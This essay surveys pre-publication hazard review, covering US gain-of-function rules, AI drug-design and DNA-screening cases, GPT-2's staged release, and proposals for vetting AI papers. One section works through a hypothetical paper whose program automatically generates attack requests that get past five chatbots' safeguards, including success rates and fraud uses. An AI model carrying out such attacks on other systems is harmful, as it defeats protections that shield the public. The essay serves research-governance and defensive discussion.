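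The rules changed again in May 2024, when the government combined its policies into one, to take effect a year later. Category 1 covered experiments with listed agents that might produce any of nine worrying outcomes. Category 2 covered work likely to create or strengthen a pathogen with pandemic potential, and required an additional review by a federal department. Under NIH procedures, a researcher who thought a project might fall into either category had to take it to a review committee at their institution, which would decide before NIH awarded the money.

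President Trump signed an order to replace the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect. The order also suspended federal funding for projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and "dangerous" ones could, for instance, make a virus spread more easily. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* encouraged all life scientists to assess their own projects. The order allowed 120 days to write a replacement, but the White House took more than 14 months.

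| US policy | Research covered | Main reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | The funding agency and, later, the researcher's institution |
| 2017 | Projects likely to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | A federal department, before funding |
| 2024 | Category 1 and Category 2, as above | The institution and funding agency, plus a federal department for Category 2 |
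| 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society | The institution, then one review body for the whole government |

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and reads it as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

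Research that only might have such an outcome can still receive funding. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal could fall into this category. If it could, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits, and an independent review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. This body must confirm that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was outside the category. Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life science funding for up to five years.

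Under the new policy, whether research is banned depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome or only the potential for one. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions will need defensible procedures for telling the two apart. The older lists of agents left out some dangers, but they let scientists look up whether a project was covered. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime supporter of stricter rules, thinks the new policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

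Huxiu also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under the policy, the suspension lasts until agencies publish their guidance and the review system is in place. One passage gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance and another gives 180, so the deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or falls on 16 January 2027. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance by the earlier date.

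The policy has only one paragraph on publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for such papers, and editors could consider a stricter review than usual, but neither is required. A scientist's plan for reducing risks can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. Under the policy, an information hazard can count as one of the serious consequences of an experiment, so reviewers can think about the eventual paper when they read the proposal, but nobody has to look at the paper itself.

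### Work that no federal funder sees

Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. Those that do receive it must also look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. The ban applies only to federal money, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that stopping dangerous work with other funding would take further legislation, which an interagency group is to explore.

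Research done entirely on computers remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on a restricted list. A scientist may use federal money to design a new virus on a computer, and needs a review only when planning to make it. This rule is sensible if the main fear is an accident, since a computer design can't infect anyone. It protects less well against misuse, because a published design could save someone else the hardest part of the work. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), another interagency group will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

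Researchers from several universities have warned that developers often release AI models for biology without basic safety assessments (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). AI companies sometimes learn of risky projects that a funder would not hear about. In September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people might have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers had sought help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to tell what such users intend.

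### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about the misuse of AI. The company designed possible drugs with software that was normally set to avoid toxic molecules. For the talk, its scientists set the software to favour them. In less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

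Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described the exercise in general terms in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, without publishing the new molecules or a working copy of the altered software. They hadn't made any of the molecules, so they did not know how many were as poisonous as the software predicted, and readers could not check either.

Urbina and his colleagues published an idea hazard but withheld the data hazard. The idea was probably worth little to most attackers. The chemist Derek Lowe pointed out at the time that anyone who wanted to poison people could save effort by using an existing nerve agent. Making and handling a nerve agent is also much harder than drawing one. The article was more useful to companies that design drugs, because Urbina and his colleagues admitted that they had worked in the field for years without thinking seriously about this kind of misuse.

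Two of the four authors, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, specialised in arms control, so the team could competently check the hazards itself. No US rule on dual-use biology required such a check. Even the broad 2026 policy would not have stopped the exercise, because it took place entirely on a computer and dealt with chemicals, not biological agents.

### The paper on screening DNA orders

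Laboratories can order DNA by post, and many companies that make it use software to check whether an order matches a known toxin or pathogen. In 2023 Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI programs for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins that this software often failed to recognise. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

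Like the weakness in the five imagined chatbots, the flaw was in software that a few developers could update. The researchers confidentially told DNA companies, software developers and government officials about it, and spent about ten months working with them on a fix. The updated programs detected, on average, about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to work as toxins. They still missed about 3%, which is a reason to be careful about publishing the details even after the fix.

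A first account appeared as a preprint in December 2024, about 14 months after the work began. *Science* published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025, after review by its editors and referees. The delay before the preprint let the developers finish their repairs, so it is easier to justify than a fixed embargo like DeepMind's.

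The paper explains the problem and the results but leaves out data and code that might help someone evade the checks. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to this material, which it has sorted into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants say who they are, where they work and why they need the material, and a committee of experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they may use it, which can include a duty of confidentiality. The organisation can release items publicly once they no longer seem dangerous. Microsoft gave the organisation money to keep the system running, and described the arrangement as the first of its kind that a leading journal had formally endorsed.

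NSABB had wanted a similar system for the bird flu papers thirteen years earlier. Setting one up was easier in 2025, partly because the authors had planned for it and an independent organisation was willing to run it. The authors also had time, whereas officials in 2012 were trying to invent a system while two journals waited. Fewer people needed the details in 2025, since the main users were developers of screening software rather than health laboratories across the world.

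Managed access lets an independent specialist test the paper's claims against the data, which Urbina's readers could not do. It also depends heavily on the committee. A committee that is too generous may let the material leak, and one that is too strict may keep out the critic most likely to find a mistake. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a research institute, points to human genome databases as a precedent for sharing sensitive data with legitimate researchers. The precedent is encouraging, but a leak from a genome database would mostly harm the privacy of the people in it, while a leaked method for getting past DNA screening could endanger people who had no connection with the research.

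The paper's value also depends on DNA companies screening their orders. In November 2026, *Science* reported that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA and that biosecurity experts had praised them, with reservations, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### A search through 52,713 preprints

The AI drug-design article and the DNA paper were unusual because their authors knew from the start that the subject was sensitive. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for sensitive material in ordinary papers. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025.

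A simple keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms left 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each abstract three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from US rules on dual-use research and three from the rules on pandemic pathogens. The researchers devised the other five to detect practical details, such as production methods. They flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

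That happened to 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 met the threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a practical one. Some met it on more than one kind of criterion, including 13 that met it on all three.

A flag is only weak evidence that a paper is dangerous, so those numbers are less alarming than they sound. A paper can meet one of the pandemic criteria just by involving a pathogen that could spread widely, so a study of a vaccine against such a pathogen might qualify. GPT-4.1 could also give points for indirect evidence, such as the choice of a particular animal. In an example the researchers gave it, a study comparing how existing strains of bird flu spread between hamsters, which health officials would want to read, scores 4 on two criteria.

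The scores also depended on the model. The same 1,000 preprints averaged 0.19 across all the criteria when scored by gpt-oss-120b and 1.16 when scored by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's own scores were not always consistent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. It reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, on only eight of the 17 criteria. Human experts did not check the scores on a large scale.

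Sharma and colleagues say they measured what information was available, not whether anyone could use it. They did not read the full papers, which contain the methods, or consider the skill and equipment that misuse would take. Information from an AI model is not enough for misuse either. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that language models frequently gave beginners incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory experiment. Newer models may give better advice.

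The study is more useful for estimating how much work a hazard check would involve. If the other 1,361 preprints were flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550 in two years, or roughly five a week. A few specialists could read that many properly, but they could not rely on the keyword search to find everything. The researchers also scored 500 preprints the search had excluded and found an average score close to zero. But even if none of those 500 had reached the threshold, as many as 0.6% of the excluded preprints could still reach it, which would be another 300 papers.

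Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors tick a box to declare sensitive content, and that journals keep abstracts open but give detailed methods only to verified researchers. Both would be easy to try. But the box relies on authors noticing the danger, and Louis Turner did not notice it when he wrote his 1940 paper on plutonium.

They also released their scores so that others could check them, which is good practice for verifying correctness. But if the data identify the flagged papers, the release also gives anyone looking for dangerous research a list of papers to read, which is the sort of attention hazard Bostrom described.

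### How bioRxiv screens its papers

Every preprint in the study had passed bioRxiv's screening, in which staff and affiliated scientists check for plagiarism, offensive or unscientific material, and anything that might endanger health or biosecurity. The study could not include rejected papers, so it does not measure how often screeners catch a dangerous one. They may have missed some of the 232, but they may also have considered many of them and reasonably decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

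Sharma and colleagues criticised bioRxiv for not meaningfully updating its dual-use policy since generative AI arrived. openRxiv, the non-profit that runs bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv, answered part of this criticism in October. Its *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) explains that dedicated human experts screen possible dual-use research, including computational work that might pose a biosecurity risk. This screening therefore covers some papers that the federal funding policy does not. openRxiv has also set up a working group on computational research.

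Software helps with the screening, but people make every decision, and authors can appeal. Submissions to openRxiv have not yet surged as they have at other servers, which presumably makes human review easier to sustain. openRxiv has not published how many papers the experts examine or why they refuse some, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the system works.

openRxiv sometimes decides that a paper would be better shared after peer review. The authors can then submit it to a journal, whose referees may not know anything about biosecurity. They can also post it on their own website or try arXiv, which has a quantitative biology section and does not ask its moderators to look for biosecurity risks.

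## Pre-publication review for AI research: what has been tried and what is proposed

The imagined team would struggle to find anyone to check its chatbot paper for hazards before posting it. arXiv doesn't ask its moderators to do this, and bioRxiv's experts handle only biology. Since 2018, though, several AI organisations have tried withholding work or reviewing it before publication, and other people have proposed more thorough systems.

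### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the language model it partly withheld in February 2019, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 could write a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) mentions malicious use only in general terms. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, lists the main fears as misleading news, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse.

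OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training code, key parts of its dataset and the full model's roughly 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It first released only a version with 124 million parameters, then one with 355 million in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. The full model came out on 5 November, as Synced reported in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the staged release gave researchers time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

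Some commentators accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". A more careful essay on fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), made the case for release because that side had received less serious thought, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

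OpenAI spent part of the nine months working with outside researchers, some of whom had access to the full model under a legal agreement. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

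OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August it had estimated that everyday use would require 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If spammers sent a million machine-written messages, a detector that caught 95% would miss 50,000, while one that caught 99.9% would miss 1,000.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delayed release may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and even its own detector would have had trouble finding GPT-2's text among ordinary spam. The trial produced useful research on GPT-2 but couldn't establish whether the delay had reduced harm.

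The delay also depended on other people's restraint. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same design more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, made his own copy of the full model and planned to publish it, then decided against it to help establish a norm of caution. But later in August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

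Several teams had held back, but one release was enough to end the secrecy, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI still waited until November. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then the delay was probably more useful as a demonstration than as protection.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued instead for releasing Grover, their model for writing fake news. When they introduced it in May 2019, they reported that it was the best detector of its own articles, telling them apart from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative. They concluded that defenders needed the model and planned to release it publicly.

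The Grover team's choice was similar to OpenAI's in one respect, since it did not release its largest model at first either. Crootof attributes this partly to OpenAI's argument. Both teams feared the same misuse, but the Grover team also had a defensive reason to share its model, which was to help people detect generated text. OpenAI acted partly for the same reason when it released the full GPT-2 in November.

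The company AI21 Labs also released a text generator of only 345 million parameters, reasoning that versions of GPT-2 and Grover that size were already public. Following precedent in this way encouraged developers to be cautious, but it also gave them a justification for release. If every developer matches the most open release so far, one bold release can change what all the others consider acceptable.

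### Secrecy as the default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the theory of safe AI, restricted publication much more than OpenAI did. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually on the condition that they expected a particular safety benefit.

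Soares's main reasons for MIRI's default of not publishing were that some of the insights might help other people build powerful AI sooner, and that researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider at every step whether an idea was safe to share. The default also matters when researchers have no time to think about hazards. At most institutions they publish anyway, whereas at MIRI they would have kept the work private.

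In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it secret, had largely failed, and its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. In 2024 MIRI said its priorities were now policy and communicating with the public, and it has since tried to persuade as many people as possible that advanced AI is dangerous.

The research may have failed mostly because the problem was too hard, not because of secrecy. Outsiders can't tell, because they never saw most of the work. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, later wrote that staff had already been told not to ask each other about their projects in case some were secret. If that continued under MIRI's 2018 policy, many results would have had fewer readers than a neglected preprint. An organization with a policy like this avoids the hazards of publication, but it needs another way to check whether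 its work is correct.

### What conferences ask about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to write a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. It received about 9,500 submissions that year and rejected four on ethical grounds. The number of ethical rejections doesn't measure how many submissions were harmful, because a conference can reject a paper on its science without judging its ethics.

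The following year NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research ethics. Reviewers flagged a few per cent of the 2021 submissions for ethics review. Many of the concerns had little to do with attackers, such as the recurring problem of papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn. If reviewers flagged 3% of the 21,575 papers in the 2025 main track, about 650 would need an ethics review, and a specialist in cyberattacks might be the right reader for only a few.

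ICML also requires an impact statement, but since 2024 it has supplied a stock sentence for authors who see nothing worth highlighting. As a result, many statements contain nothing specific to the paper. ICLR makes its ethics statement optional. At ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the program chairs make the final decision. ICLR's review form has listed potentially harmful insights and methods among the possible concerns, so a reviewer could flag the chatbot attack for misuse.

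All three conferences can therefore consider misuse, but often only after the preprint is public. NeurIPS submissions are due in May. If a team posted its paper on arXiv the day it submitted this year, attackers would have had access to it for at least two months before any ethics review was complete.

Public protest can also act as a check. In June 2020 many researchers signed an open letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university had announced in a press release that Springer would publish the paper, but Springer said it had only considered the paper and had rejected it. The protest worked best as a warning to other publishers, since the press release had already made the idea public.

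### Proposals for an earlier check

Most proposals would have the hazard check happen earlier. In their 2018 report on malicious use of AI, Brundage and colleagues recommended assessing the risks of research in technical areas of special concern before publication, and then deciding how much to share. They also suggested that developers explore sharing sensitive work only with trusted organisations, or running a system centrally so that people could use it without having a copy. They left open which areas should qualify and who should assess the risks.

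Three years later, the non-profit Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) filled in some of the details. It made two recommendations each to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals:

- Researchers should explain a paper's purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it took, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
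- Leaders should review consequences while a project is still taking shape, and praise people who identify risks.
- Conferences and journals should judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper is too risky to publish.

The separation in the last item matters because authors know the most about their own work. If a conference rejected a paper because its author was frank about the risks, other authors would learn to omit the worst risks. Under the proposal, an ordinary reviewer would reward a thorough account, while a panel with wider expertise would judge the danger and look for a safer way to publish. Partnership on AI also warned that the panel should not rely solely on the author's disclosures.

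Reporting how much computing power a study used also serves two purposes. Other scientists need the figure to repeat the experiment, and reviewers can use it to roughly estimate how much an attacker would have to spend. Many more criminals could afford a method that costs $500 to copy than one that costs $50 million.

Crootof proposed that reviewers look beyond deliberate misuse to accidents and slower damage to society. They would consider how likely and how lasting the harm is, what the public would lose if the work stayed secret, and whether the people harmed would find out, trace the cause and have a way to get compensation. The last question could change the verdict. A bank that loses money to fraud will probably notice and investigate, but a person refused a loan because of a hidden flaw in a model may never learn why.

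Crootof thought different harms might need different reviewers, from the research team to an international organisation. She also suggested that governments and charities make grants conditional on a thorough risk assessment, which would put the check at the funding stage, as US policy now does for biology.

Partnership on AI encouraged the field to explore an advisory body like the NSABB, preferably before a disaster forced it to. It noted that the NSABB covers only one country, and that because the board reversed its advice on bird flu, it is hard to know whether journals would have followed the original advice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to new models. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that an unflattering report would lose them access to the next model.

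Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed these debates in 2023 and gave AI laboratories recommendations covering both papers and models. Laboratories are the easiest place to start because a manager can require review before anyone uploads a file. They also have the strongest commercial interest in the outcome. The machine learning researchers who supported pre-publication review in Zhang and colleagues' survey endorsed only this kind of internal discussion.

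### The chatbot paper goes through review

Nobody yet runs a system that combines these proposals for AI papers. Under such a system, a team whose program writes attack requests automatically would fill out a short form before posting anything. Partnership on AI suggested extra scrutiny for techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable. The program would meet that criterion, so the team would send its manuscript to a small review office.

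The office records the date so that the authors can later prove they were first, as Breit let wartime physicists do. It then chooses three reviewers from a pool of paid experts who have signed confidentiality agreements. One studies attacks on language models, another investigates fraud, and the third has repaired chatbots already in public use. None of them works for the five developers. They decide by majority. If each independently errs 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, whereas giving each a veto would block 27% of beneficial papers.

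The reviewers check correctness first, because the rest of the review depends on whether the paper's claims are true. The security researcher runs the team's code on an isolated computer. The team reported that the attack succeeds 80% of the time on all five chatbots. She gets 76% on four of them but 31% on the fifth, where the team had counted partial answers as successes. The team corrects the figure, which would have been published with the mistake in an ordinary preprint.

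Next, the reviewers consider who might use the paper. The fraud investigator thinks most of the extracted answers would save a criminal little time, since similar material is easy to find online. The exception is the scripts the program can produce in 20 languages for impersonating bank staff, which a large gang could write itself but a lone fraudster could not.

The engineer then estimates that the four developers who run their chatbots on their own servers could repair them in about six weeks. The fifth has released its model's weights, so its repairs would not reach existing copies or the shops and hospitals that rely on them.

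The panel can now choose among several verdicts, and it can give different verdicts on the text, the code and the attack model's weights.

| Verdict | What would justify it for the chatbot paper |
|---|---|
| Publish | The developers have already repaired the weakness, or the attack barely works |
| Delay | The developers need a limited time to make repairs |
| Redact | A general description would warn defenders, while the details would mostly help attackers |
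| Restrict access | Some defenders need the code to test their repairs |
| Withhold | The harm would be severe, no repair exists, and even a warning would give the method away |

The panel recommends delaying the paper by 60 days, then publishing it with the corrected success rates but without the working requests. Security teams could apply for the code through a system like the one for the DNA-screening paper. The research team would not release the attack model's weights, because the weights would help unskilled attackers most and defenders could test their fixes without them.

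Partnership on AI describes several kinds of delay. If the authors agreed to wait until every developer had finished its repairs, a slow developer could hold up the paper indefinitely, which a fixed date avoids. The panel also names two events that would bring publication forward: another group announcing the same attack, or criminals starting to use it. After six months, the office reviews the code to see whether the restrictions are still useful.

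The authors think the redactions go too far, because other researchers need a few working requests to understand the method. They appeal to two new reviewers, who read the first panel's written reasons and let the authors include three requests that no longer work on the repaired chatbots. If the authors had lost, they could still have published the full version, as cryptographers could under the NSA's voluntary scheme. Because the panel only advises, a US university would also be less likely to lose its exemption from export rules.

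### Objections

A review office would have to find the dangerous papers among many more harmless ones. Suppose 40 of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 were dangerous. A screening program that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would send reviewers 36 dangerous papers and about 2,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged papers would be dangerous, and the program would miss four dangerous papers.

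Reviewers could cope with this by working in two stages. If one person spent an hour on each flagged paper, and a panel of three then spent eight hours each on every one of the 100 most worrying, the review would take about 4,400 hours a month, or roughly 28 full-time staff. These numbers are assumptions, but they suggest that the AI industry could afford the staff, and that the work would be far more than arXiv could ask of volunteers. Screening only AI papers would reduce the workload.

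Few people understand both machine learning and crime, and money alone won't fix that shortage. Partnership on AI acknowledged that peer review was already overburdened and that academics have more reason to write papers than to review them. It proposed a database of experts but noted that some might have no employer willing to pay for their time. A shared office could pay them and would use scarce specialists more efficiently than having every conference recruit its own. But it would have to turn papers away or accept weaker reviews until more people learned to do the work.

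Expert reviewers often have conflicts of interest. A competitor might steal the idea or recommend a long delay, and a developer might exaggerate the danger of a paper that embarrasses it. A recorded submission date and a ban on reviewers from affected companies remove the most obvious conflicts, but not all of them, because many AI researchers have worked for one of the large companies or hope to. Fraud investigators and other outsiders have less at stake, which is another reason to include them.

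Confidential material can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If each person who sees a manuscript has a 1% chance of leaking it, three reviewers add a risk of about 3%, while 30 would add 26%. Panels therefore have to stay small, and most reviewers don't need to see the code. Even a review that might leak compares well with immediate publication, which gives everyone the paper at once.

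An advisory system cannot stop someone who disagrees with its verdict from posting the paper on a personal website or a foreign server, and a delay can benefit a less careful rival who releases a similar system first. But review can still help the many authors who would act responsibly if they recognised the danger. Leahy had planned to release his copy of GPT-2 but decided against it, though no law required him to. Conferences could also reach authors abroad, since researchers from many countries want to publish at NeurIPS. Organisers could, for example, ask anyone submitting a high-risk paper to show that they had sought a review before posting it.

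For a doctoral student competing with a large laboratory, a two-month delay could mean losing a job as well as credit for the discovery. Big companies can absorb the delay and pay lawyers to fill in the forms. Partnership on AI feared that review could disadvantage small organisations in this way, and suggested a quick route for low-risk papers. Free review and a recorded date would also help. A small team might gain from the system, because it would get advice from a fraud expert it couldn't otherwise afford.

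A company could also cite safety to protect a trade secret, as critics suspected when DeepMind introduced its embargo. Crootof answers that researchers can disclose what a system does and why they are withholding part of it, so that outsiders can criticise an implausible excuse. This only works if the company admits that the paper exists. An independent office could record each paper and the reason for withholding it when the decision is made, then publish the number of withheld papers every year. Partnership on AI suggested that authors also disclose any corporate edits to their papers, but did not say how to enforce this.

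Two risks would remain even in a well-run system. Readers might assume that a paper is safe because it passed review, although the reviewers could have failed to foresee a harmful use. Criminals might also try to steal a detailed account of how a paper could be exploited. The office can keep that account confidential, but outsiders would then have less evidence for judging the office's decisions.

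### Why US reviews of models don't cover papers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told officials to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable AI models before release. Under the framework, a developer can give the US government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

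OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies discussed the finished framework at the White House on 4 August and agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited sources who said the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models. Smaller laboratories worried that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

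The framework supplements older arrangements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five leading US developers were giving CAISI early access to their models, and that it had completed more than 40 assessments. A review of that size is far easier to staff than a review of papers, since in September alone arXiv received about a thousand papers for every assessment CAISI had completed by then.

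Models are also easier than papers to test for hazards. An examiner can ask a model to break into a practice network and measure how often it succeeds. No such test exists for a paper, because its effect depends on its readers. If a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can still change it after release, but it can't change the copies of a paper that people have downloaded.

The June order covers models and does not mention research papers. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or publishing models. A company could voluntarily give a model to the government for 30 days and publish a paper explaining its training method the same day. The paper might help a foreign developer build a similar model, even though the government had not finished examining the original.

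The government can use export law to compel AI companies instead of relying on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily comply otherwise. The order concerned access to finished models. Export rules generally do not cover published information, so the same power would not ordinarily stop Anthropic from publishing a paper about the models.

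The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before they could release a model. The bill is still in committee. It too covers models, so a university team that published a dangerous method without releasing a model would have nothing to submit.

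The EU's AI Act also has no system for approving papers. It lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but it exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

The older US laws on classified information, nuclear weapons data and secret inventions apply to AI papers as to any others, but none requires a researcher to submit an ordinary AI paper for a hazard check. A law that did would face the same constitutional objections to prior restraint that protected cryptographers.
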